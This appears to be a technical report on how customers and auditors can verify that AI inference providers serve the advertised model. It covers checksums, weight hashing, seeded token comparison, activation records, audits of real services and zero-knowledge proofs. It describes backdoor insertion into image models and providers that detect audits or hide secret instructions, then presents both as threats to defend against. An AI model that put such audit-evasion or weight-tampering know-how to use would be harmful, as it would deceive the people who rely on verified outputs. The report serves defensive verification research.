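Checking every multiplication takes extra computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. Huang and colleagues found in their tests that errors did the most damage in layers that reduce the number of values per token, while layers that increase it tended to dilute the errors. They therefore put checksums only on multiplications that reduce the number of values or leave it the same.

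*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every result against an upper limit. Each entry of C comes from one row of A and one column of B, and its size can't exceed the product of their lengths. In the example, the longest row, [3, 4], has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the longest column, [6, 8], has length 10, so no entry of C can be larger than 50. The wrong value 58 exceeds this limit. But this check would miss an error that changed 50 to 42 or 19 to 49, while the column sums would reveal either one.

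| Method | What it caught | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full checksums | The standard for the comparison with norm bounds | 12% on an Ascend processor (Gao and colleagues), about 6–13% on an NVIDIA L40S (Altenbernd and colleagues) |
| Selective checksums | Errors behind 80–90% of the lost accuracy | Covers 31–32% of the matrix arithmetic, running time not measured |
| Norm bounds | 99% of what full checksums caught in ordinary models, 55% in routers | Under 5%, and near zero for the larger models |

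The 99% figure is relative to full checksums, which missed many small errors. It comes from tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, in which the researchers flipped between 1 and 256 bits in a layer's output. The overheads for the L40S exclude the time needed to set the tolerance or limit, which the researchers measured separately.

Norm bounds were poor at detecting errors in routers. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A small error in the router can send a token to the wrong expert without exceeding any norm bound. The router has less than 0.1% of the weights in the model that Huang and colleagues examined, so full checksums there would add little overhead. An operator could use full checksums for the router and norm bounds for the larger layers, though the study tested norm bounds only on the router in models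 with experts.

The experiments behind the table also leave out several faults. Altenbernd and colleagues changed outputs but not weights, and they didn't check the multiplications inside the attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens. Neither method detects a damaged cache entry, because the multiplication that uses it is still computed correctly. Huang and colleagues' selective checksums use the column check, so they have the blind spot for changed weights described above.

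Real hardware may also fail outside matrix multiplication. In their training study, Altenbernd and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on faulty machines from a production data center. Checksums on matrix multiplication missed most of the errors, probably because the faults were in other parts of the processor. The coverage figures all come from simulated faults, so I would treat them as optimistic.

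A simpler check is to generate the first token of a response twice and start again if the two differ. Huang and colleagues report that this caught 82% of the harmful arithmetic errors and made users wait 3.4% longer for the first token. The check suits services that turn off random sampling. It can easily miss a changed weight or a damaged cache, because either one affects both attempts and can produce the same wrong token twice.

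### How often to hash the weights again

A digest of the weights in memory also catches changes small enough to fall within the tolerance. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) demonstrates such a check against an attack on a desktop computer whose CPU and graphics processor share memory. The attack changes weights after the program loads them and before the first request. It planted backdoors in three image-recognition models. The backdoors worked on an average of 89% of the prepared images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from about 92% to 86%.

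As a defense, the researchers computed a SHA-256 digest of the weights in advance and compared it with one computed from memory just before the first request. If the two differ, the program does not run. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for 262 KiB of weights and 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB. At the latter rate, our 140 GB model would take about 19 minutes. The check runs only once, so it doesn't detect later flips.

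To catch later flips, the server has to repeat the check, and the operator has to choose the interval. If a weight changes at a random moment, the server uses it for half an interval on average and for a whole interval at worst, plus the time the hashing takes. Hashing on the GPU, as in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, makes short intervals affordable. Suppose that one pass over our model takes 8 seconds, that the server stops answering during the pass, and that it otherwise gives 10 responses per second:

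| Interval | Serving time lost | Average time with a wrong weight | Responses given in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13% | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 1.3% | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 1 day | 0.01% | 12 hours | 432,000 |

Checking the weights every hour seems a reasonable start for a server with ECC and no other customers on its GPUs. If such a server had one undetected flip a year, it would run with a wrong weight for about half an hour that year. A shared card without ECC should be checked every few minutes or, preferably, replaced. When a wrong answer would be harmful and the results aren't urgent, as in an overnight analysis of medical records, the operator can hold back the results until the next check succeeds. The checks should also run at unpredictable times, since an attacker who knows the schedule could restore the weights just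 before each one.

Serving programs often rearrange weights as they load them, so a digest of the weight files won't match a digest of the weights in memory. To get a reference digest, the operator can load the verified files in the same way on a separate trusted machine and hash the memory there. If a server used the first digest of its own memory as the reference, it would treat a weight that changed during loading as correct.

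Stored sums check the weights at every use but miss small changes. Hashing complements them because it detects even the smallest change, though possibly an hour late. Both methods protect an honest operator from faults and from other people's attacks. They give a customer evidence only if the attested software on the server runs them.

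## Testing outputs against a reference copy of the model

If a model's weights are public, a customer can check a provider without having to trust the provider's server. The customer downloads the weights, verifies the developer's signature and runs this reference copy on a trusted machine. The customer then sends the same prompts to the reference copy and the provider, and compares the answers. This comparison is difficult because the answers often differ even when the provider is honest.

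### Why honest runs differ

Random sampling is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers, and a customer can turn it off by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), but its answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a 235-billion-weight Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

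The differences come from rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab points out that kernels, the programs a GPU runs for a language model, normally give identical results when they process an identical batch. This is evidence against the explanation of many engineers, who attribute the differences to the GPU's parallel cores because they may finish in any order.

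The batch size changes with load, since a busy server computes more requests together than an idle one. With few requests, a kernel may split each long sum into more pieces to keep all the cores working, so it adds the numbers in a different order. Usually this changes only the last digits of some intermediate results. But if two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

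Changing only the load on a server can change its answers as well as their wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A customer who treated every difference as fraud would therefore accuse honest providers.

### What identical runs cost

A provider can remove this variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The first version was slow. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

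vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now have a deterministic mode of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's. Reports of the cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, while *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's total output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further problem: if only one of 11 requests in a batch needs a reproducible answer, all 11 have to use the slower kernels, and output falls by 56%.

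Newer designs add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the serving program switches between them as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control this switching and makes them constant before the server starts. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch shape constant for the request that needs protection.

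| Method | Reported cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59–6.34 times as long per output token (Xin and colleagues) |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | 2.83–10.3 times as long per output token (Xin and colleagues) |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times as long per output token (Xin and colleagues) |
| BlockLock | 0.5–0.8% more delay, in batches of four (*BlockLock*) |

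The two lowest figures come from the designers' own tests. If they hold up elsewhere, speed will no longer be a good reason to refuse reproducible serving. The customer still depends on the provider to enable it. To reproduce an output bit for bit, a verifier also needs the same GPU type, software versions and fixed settings, which a provider with its own kernels may not want to disclose.

### Recording the conditions of a run

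A provider can also leave its serving software unchanged and record the conditions under which it produced each answer. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what a verifier needs to repeat a run exactly:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the server used
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
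- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A server that mixes new prompts with ongoing answers in the same step must also record which are which and how long each one is. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same type. The content of other users' requests never affected the result.

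The exception was a few kernels that let GPU cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these only in some software for integer-quantized models. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave repeatable results with one kernel but different results each time with another, so a provider can avoid the problem by choosing a kernel that gives repeatable results.

Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU, so the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. In a test on the attention step of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, using a 4,000-token text, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs also sometimes process texts shorter than 250 tokens with proprietary kernels that the program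 can't imitate.

In this scheme, the provider stores a digest of a late intermediate result for each answer, and the verifier recomputes a random sample. Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would take about three server CPUs, and imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. A sample of this size has a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records.

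Because the comparison is exact, a cheating provider can't hide changes within a tolerance. But the provider has to keep the records and show them to the verifier. Cankaya intends the method for inspections under international AI agreements, where a treaty could require this. An ordinary customer usually has no way to make a provider do it.

### Comparing tokens with a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a response strays from the reference copy's output, allowing for slight differences between honest runs. The paper's Token-DiFR method works at any temperature because the sampling program computes its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.

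At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most serving programs then add random noise to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, chosen so that each token wins with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. A check with Token-DiFR works as follows:

1. The client sends a prompt together with a seed and the sampling settings.
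2. The provider generates a response and returns it.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the response through the reference copy in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position.
4. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and computes each token's total, logit + T × noise, where T is the temperature.
5. The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The result is the token's score, which is zero if both chose the same token.
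6. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

In step 3, the reference copy processes the provider's text instead of generating its own. If rounding changes a token early in the response, the verifier continues from the token the provider actually chose, so the change doesn't make everything after it look wrong. A GPU can also typically process three to five times as many tokens per second this way as it can when generating text.

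Suppose the response so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the temperature is 1. With invented numbers, and only three possible tokens, the verifier might compute:

| Next token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6.2 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| located | 5.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Sydney | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The verifier would have picked "located". If the provider returned "Canberra", rounding could explain it, since the difference is only 0.1. "Sydney" would be much harder to explain. These logits give it a probability of about 2.5%, so without the seed, an honest provider could say it was drawn by chance. With the seed, the noise is fixed, and "Sydney" could be picked only if the provider's logits differed from the verifier's by 1.7 in total.

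When the researchers ran an unaltered Llama model with 8 billion weights on the verifier's type of GPU, 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less. When they quantized the weights to 4 bits, 1% of tokens scored above 1.04. If a sampling filter excludes the provider's token, the token gets a fixed maximum score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

### What Token-DiFR detects

More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, and a slightly altered model often matches on over 95%. A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier has to combine many. Karvonen and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also report a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The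 table shows results for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the hardest of the three they tested.

| Change made by the provider | AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens | Strict AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cache quantized to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.587 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
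| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A verifier who needs to avoid false accusations should use the strict figure of 0.977, or collect 1,000 tokens (only a few pages of text), which brings both figures to 1.000.

The small temperature change went undetected because the researchers had combined honest runs from different types of GPU, which widened the range of acceptable scores. When the verifier used the same GPU type, GPU arrangement and serving program as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Cross-entropy, a simpler statistic, also did better here. It measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the reference copy and doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several statistics together,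 partly because a provider with a quantized model can easily evade cross-entropy by adjusting the temperature until its average score looks right. In their test, this brought cross-entropy's detection rate nearly down to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

A sampling bug that affected only 1% of tokens was also hard to detect from the average score. The researchers found it using 10,000 tokens by counting only the largest scores.

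A verifier has to judge which honest runs to use for comparison. When the researchers ran the unaltered Qwen model in a different serving program, its outputs differed from the reference about as much as those of a model with an 8-bit cache. They left those runs out of the baseline, so a provider that honestly used that program could fail the test. A verifier should decide which programs are acceptable before testing any provider.

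Token-DiFR also requires the provider to accept seeds and disclose how its sampler uses them. The researchers didn't test it with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Speculative decoding changes how the server uses random numbers. The researchers propose a version of Token-DiFR that handles this, but the provider would have to record how it chose each token.

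### Records of the model's internal values

A provider can give the verifier more information than the text contains. A model produces a long list of intermediate values, called activations, for each token before it computes the logits. A different model produces different activations even when it chooses the same token. Sending all the activations would take too much space, since the final activations for 32 tokens from an 8-billion-weight Llama model take up 262 KB.

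*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The provider keeps only the 128 largest activations from those tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It then computes a polynomial that gives each activation's value from its position. The provider stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients, which take two bytes each, so it doesn't have to store the positions separately.

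The verifier runs the prompt and response through the reference copy and compares the 128 largest activations with the values from the polynomial. The record fails if too many exponents differ, or if the fraction bits differ too much where the exponents match. For 16-bit models, Ong and colleagues allow an average difference of 10 units in the fraction. In their tests, which included different GPUs and attention kernels, the largest average difference without tampering was 6.3.

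To use TOPLOC, a provider must modify its serving software to save these activations, and send the record along with the exact tokens. The verifier must also know the whole prompt, which lets TOPLOC detect instructions the provider has secretly added. It caught every response in tests where the provider had secretly told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos. It also distinguished four models without error in a test using 2,000 prompts.

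Detecting quantization is harder. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. Karvonen and colleagues developed a related method called Activation-DiFR. It compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides can recreate. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

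Both methods share a loophole. A provider can write the response with a cheap model, run the right model once over the finished text, and send a valid record of that run. The record proves that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Cheating this way may still save money. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a model reads text three to five times as fast as it writes it, so the extra run would cost only a fifth to a third as much as honest generation. They nevertheless argue that the provider has no incentive to cheat, since it still pays to run the right model. Checking the same response with Token-DiFR closes the loophole, because the cheap model's tokens wouldn't match the seed.

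Ong and colleagues also warn that a customer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors. This matters most in networks that fine providers for failed checks.

### Testing from text alone

Many providers offer neither seeds nor activation records. A verifier with a reference copy of the model can still collect responses from the provider and from the copy, then test whether they come from the same distribution.

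Model equality testing does this directly. The verifier sends the same prompts to the provider and the reference copy and collects several responses from each. It then measures the similarity of every pair of responses to a prompt, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character. The test statistic is

D = (average similarity within the reference responses) + (average similarity within the provider's responses) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

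If both groups come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. Suppose the answer to some prompt is always "yes" or "no", and that identical answers have similarity 1 and different answers 0. If the reference copy answers "yes" 60% of the time and the provider 50%, then D = 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

Small differences take many samples to detect. If the verifier accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), telling 60% from 50% on this one prompt takes about 385 answers from each side. Telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530. Longer responses and more prompts supply more evidence, so real tests need fewer responses to each prompt. But halving the difference still quadruples the required sample, which is why these tests have difficulty detecting careful quantization.

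Gao, Liang and Guestrin used model equality testing to audit Llama endpoints in mid-2024. Their findings apply only to that period, so judging any of those providers today requires a new test.

A rank-based test requires only one response from the provider for each prompt. The verifier generates about 100 responses with the reference copy, then scores these and the provider's response by how highly the reference copy ranks their tokens. If the provider runs the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores, so its positions over many prompts should be spread evenly. A substituted model tends to make them cluster. The test requires about 100 generations per prompt, while Token-DiFR needs one pass over a finished response.

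Karvonen and colleagues report that the rank-based test doesn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, but Token-DiFR does within a few thousand tokens. Neither kind of text test can detect a change that affects outputs only on prompts the verifier never sends, such as a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase.

### Audits of real services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no seed, and scored about 500,000 tokens per service. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's looked like those of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different system prompt,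 which probably accounts for much of their difference. Auditors should therefore compare templates before drawing conclusions about weights.

Resellers carry a higher risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable, without disclosing where they send the requests. It found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

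Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. They sent specially designed prompts and compared the responses with the typical responses, or fingerprints, of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers.

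The researchers chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the other 14. They point out that a fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. A poor test score alone is weaker evidence, since an unstable service could also produce one. Whether the cause is substitution or instability, the damage may be the same for researchers who used these services, because their papers attribute results to a model that may not have produced them. Most of the models in this audit are closed, so the reference was the official service instead of a copy that the verifier could run.

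Some model developers now test other companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi K2 models, publishes K2 Vendor Verifier. It measures how often and how correctly a hosted model calls tools, meaning other programs such as a search engine, and compares the results with a reference. In the 2025 results that Karvonen and colleagues cite, some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference.

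A developer is well placed to run such tests, because it knows how the model should behave and has a reputation to protect. Tool calls matter to customers, whose software may stop working when a call is malformed. But a low score could be due to quantization, a faulty template or an error in the software that reads the calls, and the score alone doesn't show which. A developer that also sells access to the model competes with the hosts it grades, so it helps if outsiders can repeat the test.

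Developers also make mistakes when serving their own models. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks. Its servers sometimes failed to pick the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Regular comparison with a reference copy could reveal such a bug much sooner.

### When the provider recognizes the test

A provider that recognizes an audit could defeat all of these tests. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their test at temperature zero. Most customers use a higher temperature, so a provider could reserve the full model for requests at zero and answer the rest with a quantized version. It could also recognize audits by looking for well-known benchmark questions, a prompt repeated many times, or a known auditor's account.

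The verifier can make the test harder to recognize by sending prompts taken from real use, at ordinary temperatures, through ordinary accounts. The rank-based test is easier to disguise because it doesn't require repeating a prompt. Still, the provider sees every request before answering it, so a good enough filter could pick out the tests.

A stronger defense is to choose which responses to test after the provider has answered. If a client attaches a seed to every request and saves the responses, it can later pick some at random and replay them. The conference abstract of *DiFR* describes this as retroactive verification of any logged request. The provider can't recognize a test when it answers, because the audit uses the client's normal traffic. Similarly, TOPLOC requires the provider to send a record with every response before it knows which ones the verifier will check.

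The client has to send seeds all the time, because using them only during an audit would reveal the audit to the provider. A provider can still cheat customers who never send seeds, even if another customer's tests find nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that a service may switch models after a test, so the checks have to continue for as long as the customer relies on the answers.

To catch a provider that cheats only occasionally, the verifier should score each response separately instead of averaging all of them. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, tokens from the 4-bit version had an average Token-DiFR score of 0.05, and one honest run on another type of GPU averaged 0.02. A provider that used the 4-bit version for one request in 20 would raise the overall average by only about 0.0025, which is too small to distinguish from the differences between honest runs. A single 1,000-token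 response is long enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but a 50-token one isn't, so a customer who mostly gets short answers needs activation records to catch this kind of cheating.

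## Verifying inference without access to the weights

A client of a closed model cannot inspect the weights or run a reference copy. Hardware attestation can restrict the server to one set of files while keeping them secret, as long as nobody has extracted the processor's keys. A client without attestation can watch the service for changes, or ask the provider for a mathematical proof of each answer.

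### Watching a service for changes

The cheapest check compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. The client sends the same short prompt every hour and looks for a shift in the answers. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for the next token. These numbers can shift even when the chosen token stays the same.

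*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimates that an hourly check with this method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. At the paper's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, 8,760 requests with one input token and one output token each would cost about $0.13, which is close to that estimate. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. When they asked some providers for confirmation, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

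*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test in which the user records how the service responds and later checks whether the model's parameters are still the same. A detected change could come from fine-tuning, quantization or a new system prompt, and the test doesn't try to distinguish between them. Like any comparison with a service's past responses, it can't show whether the model was originally the advertised one.

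### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure for a language model:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and a commitment to its weights.
2. The client sends a prompt.
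3. The provider runs the model and returns the output.
4. The provider computes a proof that weights matching the commitment, used in this architecture, turn this prompt into this output. If the model samples at random, a published seed makes the result repeatable.
5. The client runs a verification program on the architecture, the prompt, the output, the commitment and the proof. The program accepts or rejects.

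The client never sees the weights or the model's intermediate values. The provider can also compute the proof after delivering a response, for example when an auditor selects that response.

Verification takes much less work than running the model because the verifier checks random combinations of numbers instead of every number. The column sums that servers use to catch arithmetic errors are a weak version of this idea. In the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. A cheat who changes 19 to 20 and 43 to 42 leaves the sum of the first column at 62. But suppose the verifier multiplies the two rows by random numbers, say 3 and 10, before adding them:

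- Correct result: 3·19 + 10·43 = 487
- Altered result: 3·20 + 10·42 = 480
- Predicted from A and B: the rows of A combine to [33, 46], and 33·5 + 46·7 = 487

The altered result fails. Someone who doesn't know the random numbers in advance can't choose changes that cancel out. Proof systems draw these numbers from a very large range, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that uses about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

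In a real proof, the verifier doesn't have the weight matrix B. A procedure called sumcheck lets it replace a claim about a layer's outputs with claims about random combinations of the layer's inputs and weights. The verifier works backward from the output to the prompt, which it knows. The provider proves the remaining claims, which are about the weights, against the commitment. For steps that aren't simple sums and products, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values it reveals so that they disclose nothing about the weights.

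The provider computes the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know them before its data are fixed. Anyone checking the proof can repeat the hashing, so no verifier has to be online to pick the numbers.

### What a full proof costs

zkLLM, published in 2024, needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, according to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later measured 388 seconds for the 7-billion-weight version, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

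Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, built Sable. The FlashProve figures below come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
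| Model | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times the GPU time | 41–50 times as long |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
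| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one CPU thread | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost multiples have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM on eight H100s, while Solberg compared Sable with his own inference software. He estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

Sable is meant for auditors of open models. It doesn't suit closed models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to leak the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time needed to produce a proof could also leak information about the weights.

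FlashProve proves requests in batches of 24, and its speed is measured across the whole batch. A batch of 1,024-token requests takes about 3.7 minutes. That is still far faster than VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae.

Proofs also differ in which tokens they cover. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve's default setting checks only one token per proof, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved response, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most probable. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this setting made no measurable difference to speed. FlashProve still accepts a response that someone has cut short, whereas Sable also proves where the response should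 stop and how the model sampled each token.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier that clients would normally use was not verified this way, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

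### Why the proven model differs from the served one

These proofs work with integers, but servers compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the batch and the kernel. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with an integer version that has fixed rounding rules.

The integer version is a slightly different model. Sable's version has a different most probable token from the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, Solberg cites differences at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. These differences need not make the answers worse. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

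Even so, the differences make it hard to prove a response that an ordinary server has already given. If each position has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token response will match at every position less than once in a thousand tries. Ticong reports that none of 192 saved responses from floating-point servers matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A check that required an exact match would have rejected all of them, even though nobody had substituted another model.

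One solution, which Solberg adopts, is to serve the integer version to everyone. He argues that the provider must then report how the integer version's accuracy compares with the original's. Song objects that providers would have to change their serving software, and that a provider who keeps the floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. Whether a proof succeeds can also reveal something about the hidden computation.

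### Proving a random sample

A provider can reduce the computation that proofs require by proving only some of its work, as long as it commits to all of it before learning which parts someone will check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this to whole requests. The provider commits to a reference model and, with every response, to the logits behind its choices, which take about 1 KB of storage per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then identifies itself and demands a proof only after receiving a response.

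In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) instead check a sample of the computation within a response. The provider commits to the values passed between blocks of the computation, then proves that a few blocks were computed correctly. According to Song, proving 5 of 163 blocks of a 70-billion-weight Llama model took 1,259 seconds. Only three of those blocks were chosen at random from inside the model, so a provider that cheated in half of the blocks would escape detection about once in eight attempts. The method still uses an integer version of the model and doesn't hide the weights.

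FlashProve-Next, a single-author preprint by the independent researcher Song, tries to prove samples of the floating-point computation itself. Despite the name, it isn't by the FlashProve team. The provider first commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Its server then runs normally and records the inputs and outputs of each block. After the response is finished, the provider commits to this record, and a hash of that commitment determines which blocks the provider must prove.

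The proof recalculates each sampled block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if it differs from the recalculated one by no more than a limit set for honest rounding. Rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer because every block is recalculated from the server's recorded inputs. Song reports no false rejections in tests of 1.85 million matrix and expert blocks from five models.

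Suppose a provider cheats on at least half of the computation, measured by cost. Each random sample then misses the cheating with a probability of at most 0.5, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most

0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

A provider can try more than once. If it doesn't like the selected blocks, it can change a random number in its commitment, which gives a new hash and a new selection, and discard the failed attempt without anyone noticing. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

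2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in 2.2 trillion. Song applies the test separately to the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens, so a full proof needs 315 samples. Lower thresholds need more:

| Threshold for cheating | Samples in each group | Total samples | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
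| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

FlashProve-Next's guarantee doesn't cover cheating below the threshold. At the default setting, this includes skipping just under half of the computation in a group, or replacing just under half of the tokens, in every response. The samples will often catch smaller cheats too, but the provider can keep retrying in private. A single altered token in a 500-token response would escape 105 samples about 80% of the time on the first attempt.

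Song argues that the cheats worth worrying about save a lot of money and therefore affect most of the computation, as when a provider sends a request to a cheaper model. That argument is reasonable for a customer checking whether they got the model they paid for. But the system doesn't help someone who needs to know that nobody changed a dose in a medical answer, since Song says it doesn't prevent small edits to the output.

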